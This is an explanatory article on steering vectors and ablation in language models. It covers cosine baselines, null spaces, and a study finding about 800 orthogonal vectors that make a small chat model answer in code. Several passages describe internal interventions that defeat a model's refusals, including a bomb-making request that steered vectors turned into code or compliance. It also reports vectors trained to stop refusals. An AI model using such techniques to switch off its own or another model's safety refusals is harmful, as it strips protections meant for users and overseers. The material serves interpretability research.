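# When Different Internal Interventions on a Language Model Produce the Same Behaviour

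## Directions, interventions and how they are compared

Researchers can change what a language model does without changing its prompt. While the model runs, they can add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations, or remove one direction from those activations. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to change its weights. Researchers also use the results of these methods as evidence about how a model represents things. If adding a vector makes a model refuse requests, they might infer that the vector points along the model's representation of refusal.

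Refusal vectors can point in quite different directions and still make a model refuse almost every request. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made three refusal vectors for each of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They made one by averaging activations and the other two by training. Without steering, the models comply with at least 99% of harmless requests. Adding any one of the three vectors reduces this to at most 3%. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities range from 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the least similar pair is 84 degrees apart.

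If the effect is evidence that one of the two is the refusal direction, it is equally good evidence for the other. The two may share a small component that produces the whole effect. They may start apart and converge in the later layers, or the model may have more than one way to arrive at a refusal. The refusal rate is the same in all three cases, so measuring it doesn't show which is true.

### The residual stream and its directions

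A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running activation h, the residual stream. Each layer reads h and adds its own results back:

h_next = h + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately. Because each layer only adds to a running sum, a vector inserted at one layer stays in the sum that later layers receive, unless one of them adds something that cancels it. The model's width, d, is the number of entries in h. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a width of 5120, so each activation is a point in 5120-dimensional space.

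Steering assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. On this view, a model has one direction for sentiment, another for truthfulness and another for refusal, and the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly that concept is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews the case for this hypothesis, but also reports that steering pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of test samples. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours can't be approximated well by any single direction.

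The commonest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. To get a vector for formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 pairs of prompts, one formal (x⁺) and one informal (x⁻), and averaged the differences between the activations:

v = (1/50) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, leaving formality and anything else that differs systematically between the two sets.

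A second method optimises the vector directly instead of deriving it from a contrast. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares difference-in-means vectors with vectors adjusted by gradient descent until the steered model gave high probability to a chosen target text. This optimisation does not use the activations that the model produces when it shows the behaviour unprompted. An optimised vector can therefore be very different from a difference-in-means vector and still produce the intended behaviour.

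### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds the vector at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. The push is the same whatever h was before.

Ablation takes a direction r out. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The product h·r̂ then measures how far the activation extends along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

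h ← h − (h·r̂)r̂

For example, if h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), removing the component of h along r̂ leaves (0, 4). The amount removed varies from token to token, and an activation with no component along r is unchanged.

Steering adds a direction to test whether it is *sufficient* to produce a behaviour, while ablation removes the direction to test whether it is *necessary*. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) runs both tests on a single direction for a failure that it calls derailing. Adding the direction produced derailments, and ablating it cut them from 21 of 50 completions to 9 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Some derailments remained after ablation, so necessity is a matter of degree in practice. Both tests also need a control, usually a random direction treated in the same way, because any large enough disturbance changes a model's output somehow. Nadaf applied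 the same two tests, with matched random controls, to a subspace of several directions.

Neither test shows that a direction is the only one, because any number of directions can each be sufficient for the same behaviour. If the behaviour survives the ablation of r, the model may still have been using r, with something else producing the behaviour after r was removed. Ablating one of two nearly perpendicular vectors also has little effect on the other. Removing r̂ from a vector v whose cosine with r is c leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²) times the original, which is 99.5% for c = 0.10. The result of ablating one refusal vector in such a pair is therefore almost no evidence about the other.

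### Three things to compare

Arguments about whether two interventions are "the same" often slide between three comparisons.

**The angle where the vectors are applied.** This is the cosine similarity of the vectors themselves:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so it does not show how strongly either one must be applied. It is easiest to interpret when both vectors act at the same layer.

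**The changes they cause in later layers.** Let F stand for everything the model computes between the layer of the intervention and some later layer. The change that v causes there is

Δ(v) = F(h + αv) − F(h)

and one can take the cosine of Δ(u) and Δ(v) just as one takes the cosine of u and v. Alternatively, one can ask which attention heads and MLPs carry the change, and compare those sets.

**The resulting behaviour.** Here the vectors drop out of the picture, and only the model's output counts.

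If two interventions match on one comparison in this list, they also match on those below it, but not necessarily on those above. Identical vectors at identical strength cause identical changes in later layers, and identical changes in all the activations that the rest of the model takes as input give identical output. But two perpendicular vectors can cause nearly the same change ten layers on, since later layers respond strongly to some components of a vector and not to others. Two different changes in later layers can also produce the same text. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a case in which disturbing either of two subspaces, orthogonal by construction, caused the same delayed drift in the generated text. That result covers the angle between the subspaces and the behaviour, but it doesn't compare the changes in later layers, and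 that comparison would show whether the two disturbances share a mechanism.

### How small is a small cosine?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in everyday space, nearly all pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular. It is therefore useful to compare an angle of, say, 84 degrees with the angles expected by chance.

If the coordinate axes are rotated so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine between the vectors equals the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

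| Width d | Standard deviation of a random cosine | A cosine of 0.10, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| 2304 | 0.021 | 4.8 |
| 3072 | 0.018 | 5.5 |
| 5120 | 0.014 | 7.2 |

Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2304 and Llama 3.2 3B a width of 3072, so the refusal vectors with a cosine of 0.10 are at least 4.8 standard deviations above the average for random pairs. Fewer than two random pairs in a million would have a cosine that far from zero in either direction. The overlap is still small, because the component of one vector along the other accounts for only 0.10², or 1%, of its squared length. The term "near-orthogonal" is best kept for cosines within or close to the random spread, such as those Nguyen and colleagues found between optimised and averaged vectors, which all lie between −0.04 and 0.04.

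The formula assumes that vectors are spread evenly over all directions, but activations are concentrated in part of the space, so two unrelated vectors from the same model can have a cosine well above 1/√d. When Nadaf compared directions from separately fine-tuned models, the empirical baseline was 0.11 at width 5120, almost eight times the figure in the table. It is safer to measure a baseline on the model being studied. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does something similar, reporting each cosine with its ratio to the standard deviation of a baseline. The figure of 4.8 does not show whether 0.10 would exceed a measured baseline for refusal vectors.

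The comparison also needs an upper reference value, because vectors are estimated from limited data and two estimates of the same direction will usually have a cosine below 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, estimated each emotion's direction twice, from separate halves of its ten speakers. The two estimates of "angry" had a cosine of only 0.65, and "angry" from one half had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise" from the other. A cosine of 0.60 would suggest two related but distinct emotions if the upper reference were 1, but it is so close to 0.65 that the two directions are barely distinguishable.

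The cosine between two directions also depends on how they were estimated. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, difference-in-means directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82, while directions from a regularised regression on the same halves had a cosine of 0.29. If the errors in the halves are independent, each regression estimate has a cosine of about √0.29, or 0.54, with the direction they both estimate. A low cosine between directions from two methods can therefore come from noise in one of them, without a second mechanism.

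### What counts as the same behaviour

Behaviour enters these comparisons as a score, and the common scores pick up different things.

Researchers usually measure refusal as the share of prompts a model refuses. The simplest classifier looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply without them as compliance. Cheng and colleagues use this method for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, they use LlamaGuard 2, a model trained to label replies as safe or unsafe, because a reply can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless.

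For broader traits, researchers use a second language model to judge the answers. Nadaf's judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned. Such scores are coarser than the scale suggests. This judge used only about ten distinct values, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score.

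Other scores bypass the text and use the model's probabilities for the next token. The logit difference is the model's raw score for one token minus its score for another, for instance the token that the steered model prefers minus the one that the unsteered model prefers. It is precise, but it covers two tokens out of a vocabulary of many thousands. KL divergence compares the whole distribution:

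KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)]

where P and Q are the next-token probabilities under two conditions and the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, which makes it the stricter test at any one position in the text.

"The same behaviour" always means the same on a particular score, over a particular set of prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same output for every prompt at every strength. No experiment can check every case, so in practice they accept two vectors as equivalent when classifier scores for the steered texts differ by a Cohen's d below 0.2, meaning the averages are less than a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

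Interventions with similar average effects can still affect individual samples differently. Braun trained vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects on the logit difference were similar. Their effects on individual samples agreed far less, and some pairs of vectors tended to succeed on opposite samples. A small net change can also hide larger changes in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, and scored whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. In one setting, steering raised the rate of mentions by 6 percentage points, because 22% of answers gained a mention and 16% lost one.

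A claim that two vectors have the same effect needs a comparison with the unsteered model, because two vectors that do nothing also have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues found near-zero cosines between vectors built by different methods for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA, the averaged vector's effect on the largest model they tested was 0.06 ± 0.09, which is compatible with no effect. On MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, all four construction methods had clear effects on that model, between 0.24 and 0.28. But the reported cosines are for the GPQA vectors, so they don't show that nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same strong effect.

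## Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

In July 2024 Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, mentored by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, found about 800 vectors that each make a small chat model answer in code. The vectors are all perpendicular to one another, apart from rounding error. The refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues came in threes and overlapped slightly, so a small common component could plausibly explain their shared effect. Any component shared by all 800 code vectors would have to be much smaller.

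The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has a width of 2048. A 2048-dimensional space holds at most 2048 mutually perpendicular directions, and the number of code vectors is about 39% of that maximum.

### The unsupervised search behind the first vector

Goldman-Wetzler did not start from a contrast between code and prose. His first vector came from MELBO, a method for finding behaviours that nobody has specified in advance. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced it and named it after the title. MELBO adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent until it changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form the problem is to

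maximise Σ ‖Z(θ) − Z(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

Here Z(θ) is the later activation with θ added, Z(0) is the same activation without it, and the sum runs over the tokens of one or more prompts. The length R is fixed in advance. The objective does not specify a behaviour, so whatever the model then does is a side effect of the large change in activation.

The effect of a vector depends heavily on its length, R. Mack and Turner expected short vectors to do nothing and long ones to produce gibberish. In most of their examples, an intermediate length produced fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. When random vectors of the same length changed the answer at all, they mostly just reworded it. One vector that Mack and Turner trained on a single arithmetic prompt raised a base model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

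Different random starting points can lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner also forced each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, expecting a new direction to produce a new behaviour. Goldman-Wetzler's result shows that perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour.

### Searching for perpendicular copies

Goldman-Wetzler kept the perpendicularity constraint and replaced the objective. MELBO moves the later activations as far as possible from their unsteered values. His search moves them as close as possible to the values that one existing vector, v₀, produces. It works as follows:

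1. Add v₀ at layer 8, run the model on a prompt, and average the layer-16 activations over the prompt's tokens. Call the result m(v₀).
2. Take a new vector u, compute m(u) in the same way, and adjust u by gradient descent to bring m(u) closer to m(v₀).
3. After each adjustment, subtract from u its components along v₀ and along every vector found so far.
4. Store the finished u and start again with the next vector.

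The subtraction in step 3 is the same operation as ablation, applied to the steering vector instead of the activation. It forces the steering vector to be perpendicular to v₀, so the search can't use a component along v₀ even if it would help. The procedure doesn't limit the length of u.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell to zero. A zero vector leaves the model unsteered, and we would expect the search to return one when no remaining direction brings m(u) closer to the target.

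Goldman-Wetzler tested the vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions, which the unsteered model refuses. Adding v₀ made the model write a Python class named Bomb, with fields for a name and a description but no instructions. The 14th and 129th generated vectors had much the same effect, and the 893rd produced what looks like JavaScript. With the 894th, the model wrote a paragraph of prose promising pseudo-code. Most answers past roughly the 1,030th vector contained no code, and most past the 1,300th were ordinary refusals. Goldman-Wetzler reports that the code vectors also work on other kinds of prompt.

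Some of these answers are only loosely code. The answer produced with the first generated vector contains a syntax error, and the one produced with the second is a jumble of class headers with a stray Chinese word. If only code that ran had counted, the number would probably have been much smaller than 800.

He also measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each generated vector and those under v₀, at the last token of the same prompt. The divergence stayed close to zero for about 700 vectors, then swung between low and high values before settling at a high one. He suspects the swings occurred because gradient descent only sometimes found a code vector.

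MELBO had fixed v₀ at length 7, while the lengths of the generated vectors rose to about 20 and began to fall only after roughly the 700th vector. When Goldman-Wetzler scaled some of them down to 7, the model went back to refusing. So v₀ produces code at about a third of the length that the orthogonal vectors need.

### The match at layer 16

One reader of the write-up found the result unsurprising because the nonlinear layers between 8 and 16 can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs. To check, the reader ran the model on a harmless question about feeding a cat and compared the layer-16 activations under v₀ with those under each generated vector. The cosine similarities were high for the vectors that produce code and lower for those near the end of the sequence. They were low when random vectors replaced the trained ones.

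The search optimised for agreement at layer 16, so finding agreement there is not independent evidence about how the model produces code. The reader's check shows that the match carries over to a prompt outside the training, and the random vectors show that a high cosine isn't automatic. But the check can't show that different routes to code naturally converge at layer 16, because the search would have forced a match at that layer wherever one was possible.

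Mack and Turner's own vectors give a fairer test, because their training objective rewarded large changes, not similar ones. In a run on the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, two perpendicular vectors both stopped the model from refusing a request. The changes they caused at the later layer had a cosine of 0.52 over all tokens, and of 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Part of that similarity isn't specific to the pair, since the average over all pairs of the run's 32 vectors was 0.25, and most of those vectors only reworded the refusal. But both figures for the pair are well above that average.

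### Could all 800 share one code direction?

The simplest explanation is that the model has one true code direction d, and each of the 800 vectors contains a little of d and a lot of irrelevant material. Two vectors that share a component can still be perpendicular if the rest of each vector cancels the overlap. Another reader proposed this explanation and guessed that each vector might have a cosine of about 0.3 with d, and that a high-dimensional space would have room for a huge number of such vectors.

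It doesn't. Let u₁, …, uₙ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, let d also have length 1, and write cᵢ for the cosine d·uᵢ. Subtracting from d its components along all the uᵢ leaves a remainder whose squared length is

‖d − Σ cᵢuᵢ‖² = 1 − Σ cᵢ²

A squared length can't be negative, so Σ cᵢ² ≤ 1, which is known as Bessel's inequality. If every cᵢ is at least δ, the sum is at least nδ², and therefore

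n ≤ 1/δ²

With δ = 0.3, at most 11 vectors fit. The model's width does not appear in the formula, so a wider model would not raise this limit.

For 800 vectors, the bound gives δ ≤ 1/√800, or 0.035. Random cosines at width 2048 have a standard deviation of 0.022, so this is 1.6 standard deviations above chance, and about one random vector in 18 has a cosine at least that large. If a component of this size were enough to make the model write code, anyone could find code vectors by trying a few dozen random vectors of length 20.

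That is the most favourable case, in which all 800 vectors have equal shares of d. If v₀ is a good approximation to d, it takes up much of the total. A cosine of 0.6 between v₀ and d would leave 0.64 for the other 799 vectors. Split equally, that gives each a cosine of at most 0.028 with d, which one random vector in ten would match.

The discussion under the write-up contains a looser version of the bound. A third reader allowed the vectors to have small cosines of up to ε with one another and derived

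n ≤ 2(1 − δ²)/(δ² − ε) + 1

This gives at most 23 vectors for δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01. For 800 exactly perpendicular vectors it gives δ ≤ 0.05, the figure the discussion settled on. The factor of 2 is a mistake. The derivation squares a sum of vectors, so each pair contributes two equal terms, but the formula counts only one. Without the 2, the formula reduces to 1/δ² when ε = 0. The correction matters because only one random vector in 85 has a cosine of 0.05 or more, so the uncorrected figure makes the single-direction account look considerably better than it is.

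The control with random vectors is evidence against a single direction, though not conclusive. If one random vector in 18 were as good as the trained ones, a minority of the random vectors should have matched v₀ at layer 16, and the reader who ran the control mentioned none. But the control compared activations and did not count how often random vectors produced code. Mack and Turner's random vectors are also inconclusive, because they had the same length as MELBO vectors, which is 7. At length 20, a cosine of 0.035 gives a component of 0.71 along d. If code requires that much, a random vector of length 7 would need a component 4.6 standard deviations above average, so vectors of that length would almost always fail even if a single direction were responsible.

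If we replace d with a k-dimensional subspace, the same argument gives Σ cᵢ² ≤ k, where cᵢ is the cosine between uᵢ and its projection onto the subspace. For k = 10, all 800 vectors could have a cosine of 0.11 with the subspace, and only about one random vector in 230 would have a cosine that high. The calculation therefore makes a single shared code direction implausible but leaves open a shared set of ten or more.

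### The averaging test

Turner suggested a different test, which was to average the vectors and see whether the result still produces code. Suppose that the model writes code whenever the added vector's component along d exceeds some threshold τ. For n code vectors v₁, …, vₙ, the component of their average is

d · (1/n) Σ vᵢ = (1/n) Σ (d·vᵢ) ≥ τ

An average of numbers that all exceed τ also exceeds τ, so on this account the average vector must work, however small the common component is. It should also be a cleaner code vector than any of the vectors averaged, because averaging preserves what they share and shrinks the rest.

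The plain average of the vectors did not reliably make the model write code. With the average of the first 20, the model refused. With the average of three, it began to answer the request in prose. With the average of two, it sometimes wrote code, sometimes refused and sometimes did both.

A reader then pointed out that averaging also shortens the vector. The average of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n. For n = 20 that is about 4.5, and single vectors had already failed to produce code at length 7. Goldman-Wetzler multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, and the model wrote code again.

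| Vector added | Length | Component along a shared d (single vector = 1) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generated vector | 20 | 1 | Code |
| Single vector, scaled down | 7 | 0.35 | Refusal |
| Average of 2 | 14.1 | 1 | Code, refusal or both |
| Average of 3 | 11.5 | 1 | Prose answer |
| Average of 20 | 4.5 | 1 | Refusal |
| Average of n, multiplied by √n | 20 | √n | Code |

The component column assumes the simplest case, in which all the vectors have equal components along d. The component is then 1 for a vector that works and also for three averages that fail or work only some of the time, so no threshold on a single component can produce these results. The order of the lengths does match the answers, with code at 20, a mixture at 14 and refusals at 7 and below.

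Within this family, the effect depends nonlinearly on the total length of the added vector. Length can't be the only factor, since v₀ works at length 7 and most long vectors presumably don't produce code at all. The rescaled averages also show that the vectors reinforce one another. In a rescaled average of nine or more vectors, each vector's contribution has a length below 7, which is too short to produce code by itself, but together they do produce it.

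The same reader offered a second explanation, that the averages may have failed because each vector in them was too short. In an average of three, each vector has length 6.7, just under the length at which single vectors fail, while the average itself has length 11.5. Testing a single vector at length 11.5 would help separate the two explanations. If it produced code, total length could not explain why the average of three did not. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

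Any smooth score of how code-like the output is responds linearly to a small enough push, and its gradient is then the single best direction. The averaging result suggests that vectors of length 20 are too long for this linear approximation to hold. It also limits what first-order arguments can explain here, including Venkatesh and Kurapath's result that adding a component from the null space of the model's Jacobian leaves the linearised output unchanged. Another reader suggested that the nonlinearity may come from the normalisation that a transformer applies to the activation before each attention and MLP block. This rescales the whole activation, so adding a long vector also shrinks everything else the block receives.

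The rescaling worked less cleanly for other behaviours. Goldman-Wetzler repeated the search from three more MELBO vectors: one that made the model answer as an alien species, one that made it pose science and maths problems, and one that stopped it refusing. With rescaled averages of the alien vectors, the model kept the original style but drifted off the topic of the prompt. Rescaled averages of the problem-posing vectors sometimes produced problems and sometimes stopped refusals instead, and rescaled averages of the vectors that stopped refusals sometimes produced stories.

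### Goldman-Wetzler's two hypotheses

Goldman-Wetzler offered two explanations and was not convinced by either. One is redundancy. Models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions, a condition called superposition, which makes features interfere with each other. A very common feature such as code appears alongside many others, so the model might keep several perpendicular versions of it and use whichever interferes least. If so, common behaviours should have more perpendicular vectors than rare ones. The KL curves seemed to fit this, because many vectors in the code and refusal-removing searches stayed close to the original, and far fewer did in the alien and problem-posing searches. He noted that he had seen the curves before making the prediction, and he doubted that redundancy would require anywhere near 800 copies.

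The other hypothesis is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning that the optimisation found inputs unlike anything the model itself produces, which happen to push the later layers into writing code. Their length is only weak evidence for this, because the search did not penalise length and so had no reason to find short vectors even if they existed. Goldman-Wetzler argued against this hypothesis because the vectors work across prompts and because the KL curves differed between behaviours, whereas a search for arbitrary adversarial vectors should find about as many for one behaviour as for another.

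He later withdrew the reading of the KL curves that both arguments relied on. After going through more of the outputs, he judged that the alien and problem-posing behaviours also had about 800 working vectors, which KL divergence at a single token had missed. With similar counts for all four behaviours, the evidence for redundancy disappears, and so does one of the two arguments against adversarial vectors. Since the count hardly depends on the behaviour, it seems to reflect the search, or the layers between 8 and 16, more than how the model represents code.

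A third suggestion, from the discussion, is that each vector may represent one token typical of code, such as a keyword, and the model then writes a program around it. This would explain why the plain averages failed, since an average of token vectors need not represent any token. However, the rescaled averages work, which counts against this explanation.

Goldman-Wetzler proposed testing the adversarial hypothesis directly by having the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether any of the 800 directions are strongly present in its activations. Another proposal was to start the search from a difference-in-means vector between code and prose. If the model has only a few real code directions, and the difference in means captures them, the search should then find far fewer perpendicular copies. He reported neither test, so the 800 vectors are evidence about what can make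 the model write code, but not about what normally does.

### Maths reasoning and codenames

Not every behaviour has so many effective perpendicular vectors. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, with a reward for each correct answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at layer 14 raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%, and one at layer 15 raised it to 39.2%. They then trained two more vectors at each of these layers, with all three at a layer perpendicular to one another. At both layers, the second vector gave lower accuracy than the first, and the third gave lower accuracy than the second.

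If high-dimensional space alone guaranteed many equivalent directions, ruling out one or two among thousands should have barely reduced performance. But the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. Goldman-Wetzler's search had a target value for every entry of the layer-16 activation, whereas a reward for correct answers is a much sparser signal, so the later maths vectors may have been harder to train. Accuracy is also a more demanding score than whether an answer looks like code, and the broken syntax under the earliest generated vectors suggests that they too were worse than the original.

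Ordinary training can also produce quite different vectors for the same task, even without a constraint to make them orthogonal or avoid earlier solutions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors trained to make a model treat a codename as the thing it stands for, such as "City 12345" for London or "abcdef" for division by four. Five training runs for the same function, differing only in their random seed, gave vectors with low cosines to one another. The trained vectors also had very low cosines with the difference in means between the real concept and the codename, which also performs well as a steering vector when applied at early layers.

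## Components of a vector that later layers ignore

The simplest explanation for the low cosines between the codename vectors is that much of each vector has no effect. If later layers respond to only one part of a steering vector, two vectors can share that part, differ everywhere else and still change the output in the same way.

Write o(h) for the model's logits, its raw scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary, as a function of the activation h at the steered layer. For a small strength α,

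o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of h, and each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate changes. A vector n lies in the null space of J if Jn = 0. Adding such a vector to v makes no difference to first order:

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that later layers respond only to the first, so J = (1, 0, 0). Take the vectors

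u = (1, 3, 0) and w = (1, −1/3, 0)

Their dot product is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so they are perpendicular. But Ju = Jw = 1, so they have the same effect on the output. The second coordinates don't affect the output, but in the dot product they contribute −1, which cancels the 1 from the first coordinates.

This cancellation requires extra length (u is three times as long as w), and both vectors must have an ignored part. No vector with the same effect as (1, 0, 0) is perpendicular to it, because any such vector has a first coordinate of 1, so their dot product is 1.

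Two vectors from separate methods would rarely cancel so neatly. If their ignored parts were unrelated and each vector had a cosine of c with the part they share, their cosine with each other would be about c². The two refusal vectors with a cosine of 0.10 would then each need a cosine of about 0.32 with a shared part. That is plausible for a pair but much less plausible for the 800 code vectors, because Bessel's inequality limits how much they can all share.

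An ordinary cosine gives every coordinate the same weight. To compare effects, we can weight the coordinates by how strongly the output responds to them. With G = JᵀJ, the weighted cosine is

cos_G(u, w) = uᵀGw / √(uᵀGu · wᵀGw)

Since uᵀGw = (Ju)·(Jw), the weighted cosine is the ordinary cosine between the two changes in the output. In the example, G has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so uᵀGw, uᵀGu and wᵀGw all equal 1. The weighted cosine is therefore 1, although the ordinary cosine between u and w is 0.

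The result is similar if later layers respond weakly to a direction instead of ignoring it entirely. Suppose instead that the output responds to the first coordinate with strength 10 and to the second with strength 1. The changes in the output are then (10, 3) and (10, −1/3), and the weighted cosine is still high, at 0.95.

The weighted cosine, like the ordinary cosine, does not depend on the size of the vectors. In the original example, (1, 0, 0) and (0.01, 5, 0) have a weighted cosine of 1, but the first has 100 times the effect of the second. A comparison therefore also needs √(vᵀGv) for each vector v, which is the size of the change that v causes.

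Neuroscientists had already used the same idea to explain how an animal can prepare a movement without making it. While a monkey waits for a signal to reach, neurons in its motor cortex become active but its arm stays still. Kaufman, Churchland, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical Activity in the Null Space*, fitted a linear map from neural activity to muscle activity. Much of the preparatory activity lay in the map's null space, where the effects of changes in different neurons on the muscles cancel out.

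### How much freedom each kind of sameness leaves

The size of the null space depends on what has to stay the same. If only an average score has to, such as the mean log-probability of a refusal over a set of prompts, the Jacobian is a single row g, the gradient of the score. Two vectors u and w then have the same first-order effect on the score whenever g·u = g·w. In a model of width d, a vector can therefore vary in at least d − 1 dimensions without changing the score to first order.

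| What has to stay the same | Number of linear conditions | Dimensions left free when d = 4096 |
|---|---|---|
| An average score | 1 | At least 4095 |
| The score on each of 100 prompts | At most 100 | At least 3996 |
| Every logit on one prompt | Up to 4096 | Possibly none |
| Every logit on every prompt | Up to 4096 | Possibly none |

If two weak interventions have the same average effect, we learn almost nothing about whether they point in the same direction. This follows from counting dimensions and doesn't depend on any special property of language models. It also fits Braun's finding that vectors with similar average effects can succeed on different samples, since vectors must meet many more conditions to match on every sample than to match on average.

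Venkatesh and Kurapath make a stronger claim, about the bottom row of the table. Their proposition is that within the linear approximation, any steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. It rests on three assumptions:

- The functions that the model computes are differentiable almost everywhere.
- The prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations.
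- J has a rank of at least 1, so steering can change the output at all.

The rank of J is the number of independent input directions that affect its output, and its null space has d minus that many dimensions. The proof adds any vector from the null space to v.

This works only if the rank is below d, and none of the three assumptions guarantees that. With the proof's typical figures, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,000, J has far more rows than columns and could respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its *effective* rank is lower, counting only directions in which J's response exceeds some cut-off, such as one ten-thousandth of its strongest response. But a direction below the cut-off still has a small effect, which becomes noticeable if the added component is long enough. Without an exact null space, the vectors are only approximately equivalent.

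J also changes from prompt to prompt, while the definition of equivalence covers all prompts. Some exact null directions exist for a single prompt. Models such as Llama rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing the logits, so stretching that activation along its own direction has essentially no effect. But the activation points in a different direction on the next prompt, where adding the same vector would change the output. The proposition requires a vector in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian, and each new prompt can only shrink the set of such vectors. In an appendix to an earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts don't help if all the Jacobians share a null space, but whether they do still needs evidence.

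They give a second argument, from symmetry. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged but replaces v with Av. As they acknowledge, nobody can do this to a model whose weights are fixed. The derivation also assumes a plain layer with no normalisation. Llama and Qwen models divide the activation by its size before each block, so in general A would have to preserve relative lengths. Such a matrix leaves every cosine unchanged, so it can't make two similar vectors dissimilar.

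### Adding a random perpendicular vector

The experiments in the same paper test whether steering still works after a random change to the vector, without estimating J. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added a random perpendicular vector v⊥ to each vector v. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 new prompts while steering with v and with v + v⊥, and scored the answers using lists of marker words and stylistic features such as sentence length.

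The scores barely differed, with a mean Cohen's d over ten random vectors per trait of 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, below their threshold of 0.2. For formality they also varied the strength from 0 to 2, and the average scores under the two vectors stayed within 0.023 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, the altered vector still contains all of v. The procedure scales the perturbation so that the sum is about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular component always makes a vector longer, so this limits the size of the perturbation. If the sum is at most 5% longer than v, its cosine with v is at least 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that steering tolerates some noise, but not that a perpendicular vector can replace v.

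An appendix to the earlier version supports this reading. It estimates that only 20–25% of a random perturbation falls in the null space, and that the rest changes the output incoherently, without shifting the trait. If so, the scores agree mainly because they are insensitive to the noise, and only slightly because of the null space. The current version lists measuring the null space's dimension as future work.

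A second test uses a perturbation as long as v, which puts the sum at 45 degrees to v. It compares the logits directly, through the ratio

R = ‖o(v) − o(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖o(v) − o(v_rand)‖

where o(v) now stands for the logits under steering with v, and v_rand is a random vector of the same length used on its own. R was below 1 for all three traits in both models, ranging from 0.49 to 0.90. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as support for large classes of equivalent vectors.

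R would be below 1 even if the model ignored no directions. Suppose the output responds equally to every direction, and v, v⊥ and v_rand all have length L. The numerator of R is then proportional to the length of v⊥, which is L. The denominator is proportional to the length of v − v_rand, which is about √2·L because random vectors are nearly perpendicular to v. R is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71. The six reported values average 0.70, so this test gives no evidence of a null space.

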